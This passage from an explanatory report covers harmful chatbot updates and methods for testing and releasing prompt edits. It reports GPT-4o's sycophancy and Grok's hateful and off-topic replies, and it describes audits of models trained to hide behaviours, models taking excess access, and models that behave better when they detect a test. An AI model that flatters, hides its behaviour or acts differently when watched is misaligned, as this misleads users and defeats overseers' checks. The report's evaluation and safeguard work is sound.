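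This was deliberate. The Decoder reports that Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive, said the company did not yet see how to offer unfiltered conversations and make them "really safe for everyone". The bot would have scored perfectly on a test of whether it now refused sexual role-play. The change harmed users who had built relationships around the old behaviour. Lincoln Daily News' *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* describes a man who had designated himself "married" to his companion in the app before she suddenly began to rebuff him. Seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let people who had joined before February switch back.

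De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, measured the reaction in 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about the app, using software to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 afterwards. People were also posting four times as much, so the share of negative posts rose less steeply, from about 25 to 38 per cent. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and posts with the word "refund" from 3 to 321. The researchers found no similar worsening at the same time of year in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the reaction.

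Forum posts can't establish that the update caused the distress, so the team also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update after which their companion either stayed the same or turned cold. Some participants also read that the company would let them return to the old version. The figures are average ratings of mourning on a 100-point scale.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
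|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Offering a rollback helped, but people still expected to grieve far more than if nothing had changed. When the companion had stayed the same, the offer made things slightly worse, perhaps because it suggested a hidden difference. In a similar experiment, imagining that their companion had only become better at understanding language also raised participants' mourning, from 13.9 to 21.4. Because participants imagined these changes rather than experiencing them, the numbers are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

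A later study by De Freitas's team compared Replika's change with ChatGPT's move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, roughly 20 per cent of those about Replika and 15 per cent of those about ChatGPT also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas cautions that these words are not diagnoses, and that people who post on Reddit may be unusually heavy users.

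The starting figure for Replika, 13 per cent, is about half what the earlier paper's daily averages imply, presumably because the researchers selected or classified the posts differently. Both sets of figures show a clear rise, but its size depends on such choices. Replika's users also reacted more strongly than ChatGPT's. One likely reason is that the app is built around intimacy. Another is that Replika gave no warning, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance. Comparing only two updates can't separate these explanations.

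The important point about team size is that users of both products grieved. OpenAI had many more people to plan its change, yet it cut most users off from GPT-4o and restored access only after protests, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. When users lost GPT-4o again, some people with AI companions mourned even though OpenAI had tried to build its warmth into newer models, according to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, reports that some users now write their own instructions to keep a companion's behaviour stable through model updates.

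### xAI: hundreds of tutors, three safety staff

xAI was large in some departments and tiny in others. Its human data team oversaw hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's answers so that the company can improve them. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar teams. The figures come from two people who spoke to the Washington Post for an article by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The reporters add that three senior employees with responsibility for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. Safety staff at X, meanwhile, found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact with a concern. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed questions.

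How much this contributed to the bad edits is uncertain. The three departures came months after Grok praised Hitler, so they can't have helped cause that. The safety team was tiny at the time, but its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, and the article does not mention it reviewing prompt changes. The team could hardly have kept watch over the bot as well, since keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs.

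The same article contains some evidence of a founder's influence. Musk was constantly in the office from May 2025 and pressed staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of time spent talking to Grok. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, told the reporters that he often showed her messages in which he asked engineers to make Grok more "based", internet slang for bold and indifferent to giving offence. She is in a custody dispute with him, so she is not a neutral witness, and her account doesn't connect any message to a particular edit. If her account is accurate, engineers were receiving requests about Grok's character directly from someone nobody at the company could overrule.

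By contrast, an engineer who sued xAI says Musk expected proper safety testing and the co-founder Jimmy Ba flouted those instructions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. The engineer, Devin Kim, joined xAI in 2024 and later led work on research tools for Grok. He alleges that he repeatedly warned that the company was neglecting safety, and that Ba, his supervisor, fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present his safety findings to the leadership. Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court in June 2026 (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX*, 2026).

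The complaint also alleges that Ba tried to avoid safety testing that the European Union required for a model called Grok Code 1. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* quotes the complaint as claiming that Ba "would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one" and that Musk had to intervene. Ba left xAI in February 2026.

These are one side's claims, and no court had tested them when eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) appeared. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Kim is seeking damages, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, had named him its president shortly before he sued. But his account includes dates and specific conversations, which colleagues or internal messages could confirm or contradict.

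Kim's and St. Clair's accounts are compatible, because an owner can demand both careful testing and a more provocative chatbot, but they suggest different remedies. If Kim is right, the problem was a manager who could reject an objection and fire the person who raised it, and hiring more people under the same manager might have changed little. Kim's reported claims concern model releases and testing in general, so they do not establish who approved the changes to Grok's instructions in May and July 2025.

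### Why counting incidents doesn't help

It is tempting to list the known incidents, sort them by the size of the company and see who comes off worse. The number of incidents that become public is the product of three quantities:

public incidents = N × p × r

Whether small teams are more prone to these failures depends on the share of their edits that go wrong. The number of incidents on a public list also depends on how many edits teams make and what share of failures the public hears about. Companies rarely disclose how many harmless edits they have made.

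Here are two invented worlds in which the newspapers carry exactly the same stories.

| | Edits (N) | Go wrong (p) | Failures | Become public (r) | Public incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, small teams | 500 | 5% | 25 | 4% | 1 |
| World A, large companies | 500 | 1% | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| World B, small teams | 100 | 2% | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| World B, large companies | 100 | 5% | 5 | 80% | 4 |

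An edit by a small team is five times as likely to go wrong as one by a large company in world A, but less than half as likely in world B. Someone who had only the four stories and the one story could not tell which world they were in.

Publicity also varies for reasons unrelated to a failure's seriousness. Grok answers in public, so thousands of people can see a bad reply, whereas a Larkfield customer who gets a wrong answer about baggage may never find out. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, appears to hold 46 reports on Tessa, including VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). It appears to hold only one on the Replika change, Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (2023), although Reddit users wrote thousands of posts in the weeks after the change.

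Entries can also overstate how certain a cause is. OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) attributes the swearing to the update in a summary marked as AI-generated. A researcher counting failed updates from such entries would include DPD's without knowing what it had changed.

Tafreshipour and colleagues knew how many prompt changes they examined, but they counted inconsistencies in files, which may or may not cause failures in use.

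### Size, authority, haste and review

Team size probably matters less than who reviews an edit and whether they can stop it. Two people who must approve each other's edits have more review than a company of a thousand in which one engineer can change the live prompt alone. An xAI employee could do that in February 2025, by the company's account. OpenAI had many reviewers for its GPT-4o update, but the people with authority to release it overruled the testers who had doubts. In Tessa's case, if NEDA's account is right, the organisation that understood the patients had no say in the change.

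Time pressure can affect a company of any size. Replika had 20 days to satisfy a regulator. At xAI, managers advised some employees not to take holidays in late spring or early summer 2025, and nights and weekends were regular working time. Haste makes people skip a required review, which can later look as if no review was required. The remedy is different because restating a rule that everybody breaks under a deadline won't help. The company needs a technical lock or a later deadline.

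Extra reviewers are useful only if they look for different things. If each reviewer misses half of all bad edits and their misses are independent, two reviewers let 25 per cent through and four let about 6 per cent through. If all four run the same tests and miss the same faults, they still let 50 per cent through. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update partly had this problem, because it measured the user approval that training had already rewarded. A two-person team may gain more by asking someone from customer service to read each edit than a large company gains by adding a fourth engineer.

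Small teams also have some advantages. They make fewer changes at once, so they can more easily trace a fault to its cause. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, spent weeks untangling three overlapping faults. Small teams may also need agreement from fewer people to switch a chatbot off. NEDA switched Tessa off within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots, though it had received its first complaint about the chatbot seven months earlier.

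Small teams are probably still more exposed on balance, because they more often lack a second reader and a set of tests. This judgement is based on typical habits, and the incidents do not establish it. Companies' edit logs would provide better evidence if they recorded who requested and approved each edit, how long it took from draft to release, and whether anyone later reversed it. Even then, simply comparing reviewed and unreviewed edits could mislead, because teams tend to skip review both for trivial edits, which are safe anyway, and in emergencies, when edits are riskier than usual. A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which routine edits get a second reader and comparing how often it later has to undo edits in each group.

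## Which tests would catch a bad edit before release?

Programmers look for regressions with regression tests, which rerun a stored set of inputs after every change. If an ordinary program returned 42 before the change, it must return 42 after it. But a chatbot can give two equally good replies that have hardly a sentence in common. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) therefore recommends other ways of scoring, such as having a language model grade the reply or measuring how close two texts are in meaning.

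*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of test cases covering a product's main uses and past failures. The company reruns the set whenever it changes the prompt template, the model or a large part of the documents the chatbot draws on. It looks for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of private data, and ignores differences in wording. A company that rents its model should also rerun the set at regular intervals, since suppliers often update their models without notice, as *You've Changed* (2025) points out.

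A stored set of test conversations helps only if it includes the kind of conversation that an edit spoils, and the documented failures spoiled very different kinds. Another useful check doesn't require the model to reply. Before a release, a script can assemble the full input for a few sample conversations and compare it with the text that a reviewer approved. According to xAI's July 2025 account, new code had appended old instructions to Grok's prompt, and this comparison would have shown the extra lines before Grok answered anyone. The comparison takes seconds and gives the same result each time. But the script has to run the same code and settings as the live product, and a reviewer can learn little from the changed text about how the replies will change.

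### Ordinary questions for an edit that spreads

A tester can check whether an edit affects replies on unrelated topics by asking the old and new versions ordinary questions from past conversations, excluding any on the edit's subject. The score is the share of each version's replies that bring up something the user did not ask about. A search for "South Africa" would have been enough to catch Grok's replies about "white genocide" under posts about baseball, but for most edits a person or a grading model has to read the replies.

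If the edit affects a share p of unrelated replies, the chance that n replies all look normal is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10 per cent and 50 questions, this is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The number of replies that gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad one is

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

That means 29 replies for a failure rate of 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and about 3,000 for one in 1,000.

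The formulas hold only if the questions resemble real traffic, the tester recognises every bad reply, and replies fail independently of each other. The last condition often fails. If an edit spoils every reply on one topic in ten and leaves the others alone, fifty questions on fifty different topics have a 0.5 per cent chance of missing the problem, while fifty questions on five topics have a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵). Covering more topics therefore matters more than asking more questions.

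xAI would almost certainly have caught the May 2025 edit this way if its release system had run the test automatically. An employee who circumvents the review can also skip a test that somebody has to start by hand. Ordinary questions would probably have missed the February edit, about sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation, because few ordinary questions touch on that. So the tester also needs questions on the edit's own subject, and on cases where the new line could clash with an old one. At Larkfield, those are questions that the fare rules don't cover. If the line about clear answers makes the chatbot invent a policy in a tenth of such cases, 29 of them give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen. Twenty-nine questions about lost suitcases might show nothing.

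### Hostile threads for a bot that mirrors its users

For a bot that answers in public, the tester saves real threads full of abuse or extremism, removes the names, and has the new version write the next reply through the complete harness. A grader marks whether the reply endorses the hateful content or adds to it. The tester should pair each hostile thread with a neutral one that ends in the same question. If the bot answers badly only in the hostile thread, it is probably mirroring that thread, but if it answers badly in both, something else is the cause.

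Testing a bot on hostile threads saves a great deal of work. Suppose the bot writes something hateful in one in every 1,000 ordinary conversations and one in every 50 hostile threads. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once, a tester needs about 3,000 ordinary conversations or 149 hostile threads.

This test would probably have exposed the behaviour behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, and xAI ran a version of it afterwards. The test is weaker at catching escalation, because people in a recorded thread are responding to the old version's replies. The tester can judge the new version's next reply but not how users would then push it further. Somebody also has to keep adding to the collection as people invent new jokes and code words.

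### Task suites for lost ability

Detecting the effect of the length limit in Claude Code required a large set of coding tasks, because the limit made the assistant only slightly worse. Such tasks are easy to score, since the finished program either passes its tests or doesn't, but it is hard to get enough of them.

Suppose the old version solves 60 per cent of tasks and the new one 57 per cent. If each version gets its own random sample, the number of tasks per version is

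n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if the edit had no effect, a difference would still count as significant in 5 per cent of comparisons. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. The answer is about 4,200 tasks for each version.

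Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both versions the same tasks and analysing the differences task by task. The number then depends on d, the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If d, the share of tasks on which the two versions' results differ, is 10 per cent, the old version alone succeeds on 6.5 per cent of all tasks and the new version alone on 3.5 per cent. About 870 tasks are then enough, each run once under both versions. Pairing helps less as d grows, and at 30 per cent the team needs about 2,600 tasks. If the two sets of results were unrelated, d would be about 49 per cent and pairing would not reduce the number of runs needed.

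The same formulas show what a set of a given size can detect if the starting success rate is 60 per cent and the significance and power are unchanged.

| Tasks per version | Smallest detectable fall, separate samples | Smallest detectable fall, same tasks, d = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 points | 6 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 4 points |
| 870 | 7 points | 3 points |
| 4,200 | 3 points | 1.4 points |

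A team with 200 test cases can therefore rule out a very large loss, but a clean result is almost no evidence against a loss of two or three points. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, even a two-point gap between two models on a few thousand items is often within the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which each score has a standard error of four points. Without pairing, two versions would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant.

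Both formulas also treat each task as independent, and related questions break this assumption. For a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller's recalculated standard error was three times what the simple formula gives. Rewording a question creates the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions for a trait, each in six different wordings, but counts only the 30 as independent.

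Running each task several times and averaging the scores is a safer way to reduce noise than lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because it changes the behaviour under test. In his example, answering every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

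Running more suites raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company runs 20 independent suites on a harmless edit, each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The company can use a stricter threshold by dividing the 5 per cent by 20, but each suite in the example then needs about 1,660 tasks instead of 870. Rerunning only the suites that raised an alarm, on fresh tasks, usually takes fewer tasks in total.

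One overall score can also hide a loss on one kind of task. In Kaplan's experiments, a single score across all his questions would have missed a shift concentrated in particular traits. But a single failed case is weak evidence that an edit did harm, because a better version may still fail some cases that the old one happened to pass. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) describe software that sorts test cases into groups of similar cases that the old version mostly passes or mostly fails. After a change to the prompt or the model, it runs a few cases from each group, looks for changes in how the assistant works through them, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. Checking groups in that order found the damaged ones sooner than checking them in random order, on every dataset and testing budget they tried. They tested the software only on bug-fixing tasks,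 and it needs a log of each step the assistant took.

After the failure in April 2026, Anthropic committed to running a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. That would probably have caught the length limit, since the company found it with a broader suite. But the size of the suite matters here too. With 500 shared tasks and d at 10 per cent, a true fall of three points would be statistically significant only 56 per cent of the time.

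### Long conversations and measures of flattery

The right test for the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning after an idle hour would be a set of long sessions with a simulated pause. Testers could measure the share of sessions in which Claude repeats a step or contradicts an earlier decision, and compare it with the share in the same sessions without the pause.

Long conversations are also a good way to test for sycophancy, because a model may keep its answer after one objection but give in after the fourth. In one test, the model answers a question correctly, and a simulated user then objects several times without offering a new argument. The score is how often the model abandons the correct answer. Another test presents the same bad business plan twice, once as the user's and once as a stranger's, and measures flattery by how much higher the model rates the user's version.

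OpenAI would probably have caught the GPT-4o update of April 2025 with either measure. After rolling the update back, it said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Large effects can be detected with few conversations. If the share of abandoned answers rose from 20 to 30 per cent, about 290 conversations per version would give the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

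These tests are worse at detecting harm that builds up over weeks. A simulated user also doesn't depend on the chatbot or come back to it late at night. A team that pushes hard against one kind of flattery may get a model that refuses to admit real mistakes, so the test set needs conversations in which the user is right to object.

### People who report anything odd

The doubts of OpenAI's expert testers about the GPT-4o update would have carried more weight if the testers had not known which version they were using. Suppose 20 testers each hold ten conversations with the old version and ten with the new, in random order, and flag any that seem odd. If they flag 12 of the 200 old conversations and 30 of the 200 new ones, the decision-makers can't easily attribute the difference to the testers' dislike of change.

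People can notice faults that no test covers, but they see few conversations. In 200 conversations, they have an 18 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000. They also have to use the version that customers will get. Anthropic has said that more of its staff will now use the exact public build of Claude Code. OpenAI plans to let volunteers try some updates before launch, and has promised to block a launch over qualitative warnings even when the A/B test looks good.

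### When a model does the grading

Several of these tests produce thousands of replies, far more than a small team can read, so a grading model reads each conversation and assigns a mark or a category using a written rubric. When Kaplan tested whether a model would take more access or resources than its task required, the grader recorded whether each reply took the extra access or resources, declined them or hedged, and only declining counted as good. The grader in Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, first picks out quotations from the conversation, then bases its assessment on them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that this made the grader much less likely to invent details.

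Graders are inconsistent. When one of Petri's graders scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Graders can also be biased. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged three OpenAI models more leniently than other graders did, and o4-mini tended to give either the lowest or the highest mark.

Kaplan argues that when a team compares two versions of one chatbot, a bias that stays the same before and after the change cancels out. He also found that most of the noise in his measurements came from the tested model rather than the grader, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. He tested two small open models, and these proportions may differ with a subtler rubric.

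But even if a grader makes errors at the same rate on both versions, those errors shrink the measured difference between them. Suppose it wrongly fails 10 per cent of good replies and wrongly passes 10 per cent of bad ones. A fall from 60 to 57 per cent looks like a fall from 58 to 55.6, and the number of tasks needed per version to detect it rises from about 4,200 to about 6,700. For rare failures, false alarms are the bigger problem. If one reply in 1,000 is hateful and the grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, a test of 3,000 replies produces about 30 false alarms and three real cases. A person can read 33 replies, so the grader is still useful as a first filter, but its count shouldn't be treated as the failure rate.

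A grader's bias does not cancel out between the old and new versions if the edit changes the trait the grader is biased about. For example, a grader that scores long answers too highly will mark down an edit that shortens them, even when the short answers are just as good. To check for this, a team can have people mark a sample of replies from both versions without knowing which is which, then see whether the grader's errors are similar on each.

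Kaplan also recommends a null test, in which the team compares two runs of the unchanged version. Any difference between them is noise. He cites a comparison of successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the same version gave different answers in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases. If Larkfield's chatbot changes its answer to 7 per cent of test questions without an edit, then a change of 8 per cent after an edit is no reason to worry.

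### Automated audits

A team can have one model make up new conversations instead of replaying old ones. With Petri, a researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as a user who claims expertise and proposes a bad idea. An auditor model plays the user, invents any documents and tool results needed, and adapts to the replies. A grader then scores the transcript on 36 scales by default. Anthropic's researchers used Petri to rebuild in about 15 minutes an experiment that had originally taken more than an afternoon. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company has also linked it with Bloom, a tool for examining one behaviour in more depth.

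Petri's auditor can write the tested model's system prompt, so a company testing an edit would have to turn this off and supply its own old and new prompts. The company might also stop the auditor from rewinding a conversation to try another approach. Each audit would then produce a single transcript, which is easier to compare. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) also disabled rewinding.

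In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give the best figures on how often such audits succeed. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An investigating model then questioned each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong.

| What the investigator could use | Share of runs with a correct guess |
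|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and results from Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and the best extra tool | 58.0% |

The best extra tool had a helper model write many different text openings, which the tested model then continued outside the usual chat format. Petri's results made the investigator slightly worse overall, partly because it relied on them and explored less on its own. But they helped it identify models that defer to mistaken users, a behaviour that matters here. It succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's results, compared with 17 of 64 without them. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, Petri's results reduced the number of successes from 60 to 37.

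These rates are probably too pessimistic for a prompt edit. The company knows the text of the edit and has the old version for comparison, and nobody has trained the model to hide the change. But allowing ten guesses makes the scoring lenient, because a team that receives one correct warning and nine wrong ones has to investigate all ten. Petri's standard situations also concentrate on dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and an airline would learn more from situations about refunds.

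A model may also notice that it is in a test and behave better than usual. Petri's simulated users write oddly. Anthropic found that they use the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users do. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies, more plausible situations and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite unrealistic messages. Together they reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47.3 per cent. However, some models no longer noticed the temptations in the more realistic scenes, so the audit tested less. Replaying real conversations largely avoids odd messages.

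Audit scores need the same statistical care as task suite scores. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare models trained on differently filtered data, with 1,500 audits of each. The proposed method scored 2.91 on a ten-point scale of concern, and unfiltered data scored 2.95. The audits covered only 15 kinds of failure, and scores within each kind were similar. After accounting for this, the researchers did not claim that their method improved on unfiltered data.

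### Behaviour that nobody has thought of

Fixed tests like these only cover faults that someone has already thought of. Somebody at OpenAI had to think of sycophancy before anyone could measure it. To look for other faults, a team can also put the same varied questions to both versions and ask a language model to describe how the replies differ, without telling it what to look for.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of this. The software groups the questions by subject and collects replies from both versions. For each group, one model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes a description of the difference. A second model then uses that description to guess which version wrote replies that the first model has not seen. The software keeps only descriptions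 that work better than chance, after correcting for the number of attempts.

To test it, they gave a Gemini model a hidden personality through its instructions alone, so the experiment is unusually close to a prompt edit. They tried 36 personalities, four times each, and looked only at questions unrelated to the personality. In every run, at least one description identified the hidden personality, and on average 65 per cent of the question groups produced a description that identified it. Each description cost about nine US cents, so a run over 135 groups would cost around 12 dollars.

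In another experiment, researchers changed ten facts directly in a model's weights. A standard set of yes-or-no questions showed almost no change, but comparing full replies showed that the altered model kept drifting to Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the changed facts were about Albania. The method also seems to produce few false reports. When the researchers compared a model with a version that others had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions based on questions about personality passed the check.

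Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried a similar comparison on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using 1,000 real user messages. They found changes that Google had not documented and confirmed some by counting. For example, the share of replies with a table had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. But the comparison failed on a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Few of the 1,000 messages were likely to bring out this assumption, and it rarely appeared even in the replies to those.

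A team that compares outputs doesn't have to name the fault in advance, but its questions still have to include a situation in which the fault appears. A comparison based on single, polite questions would probably have missed Grok's tendency to match the tone of hateful threads. The method by Pope and colleagues judges single replies rather than whole conversations, so it could also miss a model that gives in only after several objections. And a failure that affects one reply in 1,000 will rarely be among the 20 pairs that the first model reads.

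Testing at only one reasoning setting can also miss a bad edit. Kaplan trained a model that can reason before it answers on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the share rose. Kaplan changed the model through training, and an edit to the instructions may have a different effect, but testing at each reasoning setting that customers can choose is a precaution that takes little extra work.

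Somebody also has to decide which differences are faults. Comparing GPT-4o's old and new outputs before the April 2025 release would probably have shown that the new version praised users' ideas more often. According to the New York Times, OpenAI's own staff had already told the company much the same, and it released the update anyway.

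## How should an edit be reviewed and released?

To stop bad edits, a release procedure must ensure that somebody runs the tests on the text customers will get, and that somebody with the authority to stop the release acts on the results. Software companies have long experience with such procedures because releases cause so many of their failures. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its engineers' guide to running reliable services, attributes most of the company's incidents to new program versions or configuration changes. Some bugs appear only in live use, so Google now assumes that every release may contain one, as Hilton explains in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017).

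### Two releases that went wrong

On 1 August 2012 the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a release missed one of its eight servers. The US stock market regulator, the SEC, describes the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The servers split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to stock exchanges. Knight was adding code for a new trading programme, and the code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and never retested the function.

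A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked, and no written procedure required a check. When the programme began, orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. According to xAI, a code update also brought unused material back into operation in Grok's July 2025 failure.

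Knight had released the code in stages, a few servers at a time, from 27 July. But the trading programme started only on 1 August, so presumably no order used the switch before then, and the staged release did not test what would happen when one did.

CrowdStrike, which sells security software for companies' computers, had a careful release process but did not apply it to the file that caused its worst failure. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two release routes. New program code went to the company's own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files with new patterns for detecting attacks had no such stages, because they were meant for responding quickly to new threats and CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made Windows computers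 crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but that was long enough to crash more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of file, which listed 21 fields, and the program, which supplied values for only 20. Every earlier file of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field, which allowed any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one. The July file required a specific value there. An automatic checker approved the file because it was written on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike had relied on this checker, on a stress test from March and on four earlier files that had worked.

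Many companies treat prompts the way CrowdStrike treated its detection files, as settings that can skip the slower release process. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* sensibly defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change, but read literally, that definition excludes both CrowdStrike's file and an edit to a prompt. A company is safer if it chooses the release process for each change based on what users might notice.

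### Proposal and approval

Suppose that Larkfield Air now has a release procedure, and the marketer who wants to add "Always give the customer a clear answer" has to follow it. She becomes the edit's named owner and writes down its purpose and possible side effects. She wants the chatbot to stop sending customers to staff when the fare rules contain the answer, but to keep doing so when they don't. Writing this down lets her see that her sentence doesn't describe this behavior, and she may replace it with "If the fare rules answer the question, give that answer first." This step takes perhaps ten minutes and catches edits whose wording doesn't match their author's intent.

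A written purpose also helps with edits that aren't supposed to change the model's behaviour. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that a specification turns rewording from an "unexamined mutation" into a change that preserves behaviour. Without a specification, nobody can say which behaviour the rewording should preserve.

The owner should also set a date for removing the line or confirming that Larkfield still needs it. Prompts tend to grow, because people add lines more readily than they delete them. In the open-source projects that Tafreshipour and colleagues studied, additions made up 30.1 per cent of the changes and removals 8.8 per cent. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses the term prompt drift for small fixes that each look harmless but together can change the product substantially. It recommends version control, which keeps every past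 version of a text, with a stated reason for each change. This takes little effort, and anyone who wants to delete a line in two years can look up why it is there.

A second person then approves the edit. They need to see the whole prompt because the changed line may contradict an unchanged one. Tafreshipour and colleagues found a prompt in which a developer had reduced the size of each block of code from 400 lines to 150 but left "Generate the next 400 lines" as the last line.

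Reading a chat assistant's full prompt takes about half an hour, based on the average of 5,630 words in the mostly leaked collection that *Configuration, Not Conscience* examined. The paper also found that thousands of words changed from one release to the next, though its method counts a replaced word twice. Nobody can weigh the effect of that many changes at once, so a company that wants useful reviews has to release edits in small batches.

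The software that stores the prompt should block an edit from being published until a second account has approved it. This lock would have stopped an employee from publishing an edit without asking anyone, which xAI says happened in February 2025. The lock also has to cover code that assembles the model's input, which xAI's later promise of review didn't cover. It can't stop an administrator who can switch it off, but it can record that someone did. The main drawback is waiting for the approver, so people in a hurry will look for ways around the lock.

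### A record of what the model receives

The text that reaches the model can differ from the approved text, as it did for Grok in July 2025. The harness should therefore record, with every reply, which instructions the model received. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) lists "Which prompt version was used for a specific run?" among the questions developers need to answer. According to *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026), existing collections of prompts typically lack both the logs needed to answer it and enforceable review rules.

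Such a record needs little storage if the harness saves each distinct text once and attaches a fingerprint to every reply. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints for 10 million replies a day take up 320 megabytes. Saving a 5,630-word prompt, which is about 34 kilobytes, with every reply would take up about 340 gigabytes. The harness should leave out parts that vary between conversations, such as the date and the customer's messages, because otherwise almost every fingerprint would be different.

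A program can then compare the live fingerprints with the approved one and raise an alarm at the first mismatch. A comparison made only before release could miss a fault like Knight's, but this check would catch it because the eighth server's fingerprint would have differed from the other seven.

Testing comes after approval. Before it starts, the company should decide which results will block the release, so that nobody can explain away a bad score when the launch date is near. It should also keep some tests hidden from the edit's author. An author who keeps rewording a line until it passes a fixed set of questions may end up with one that works only for those questions, a risk that *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* calls overfitting. Running tests costs money, and people have to read the replies and write new questions as the old ones become familiar.

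### A small share of users first

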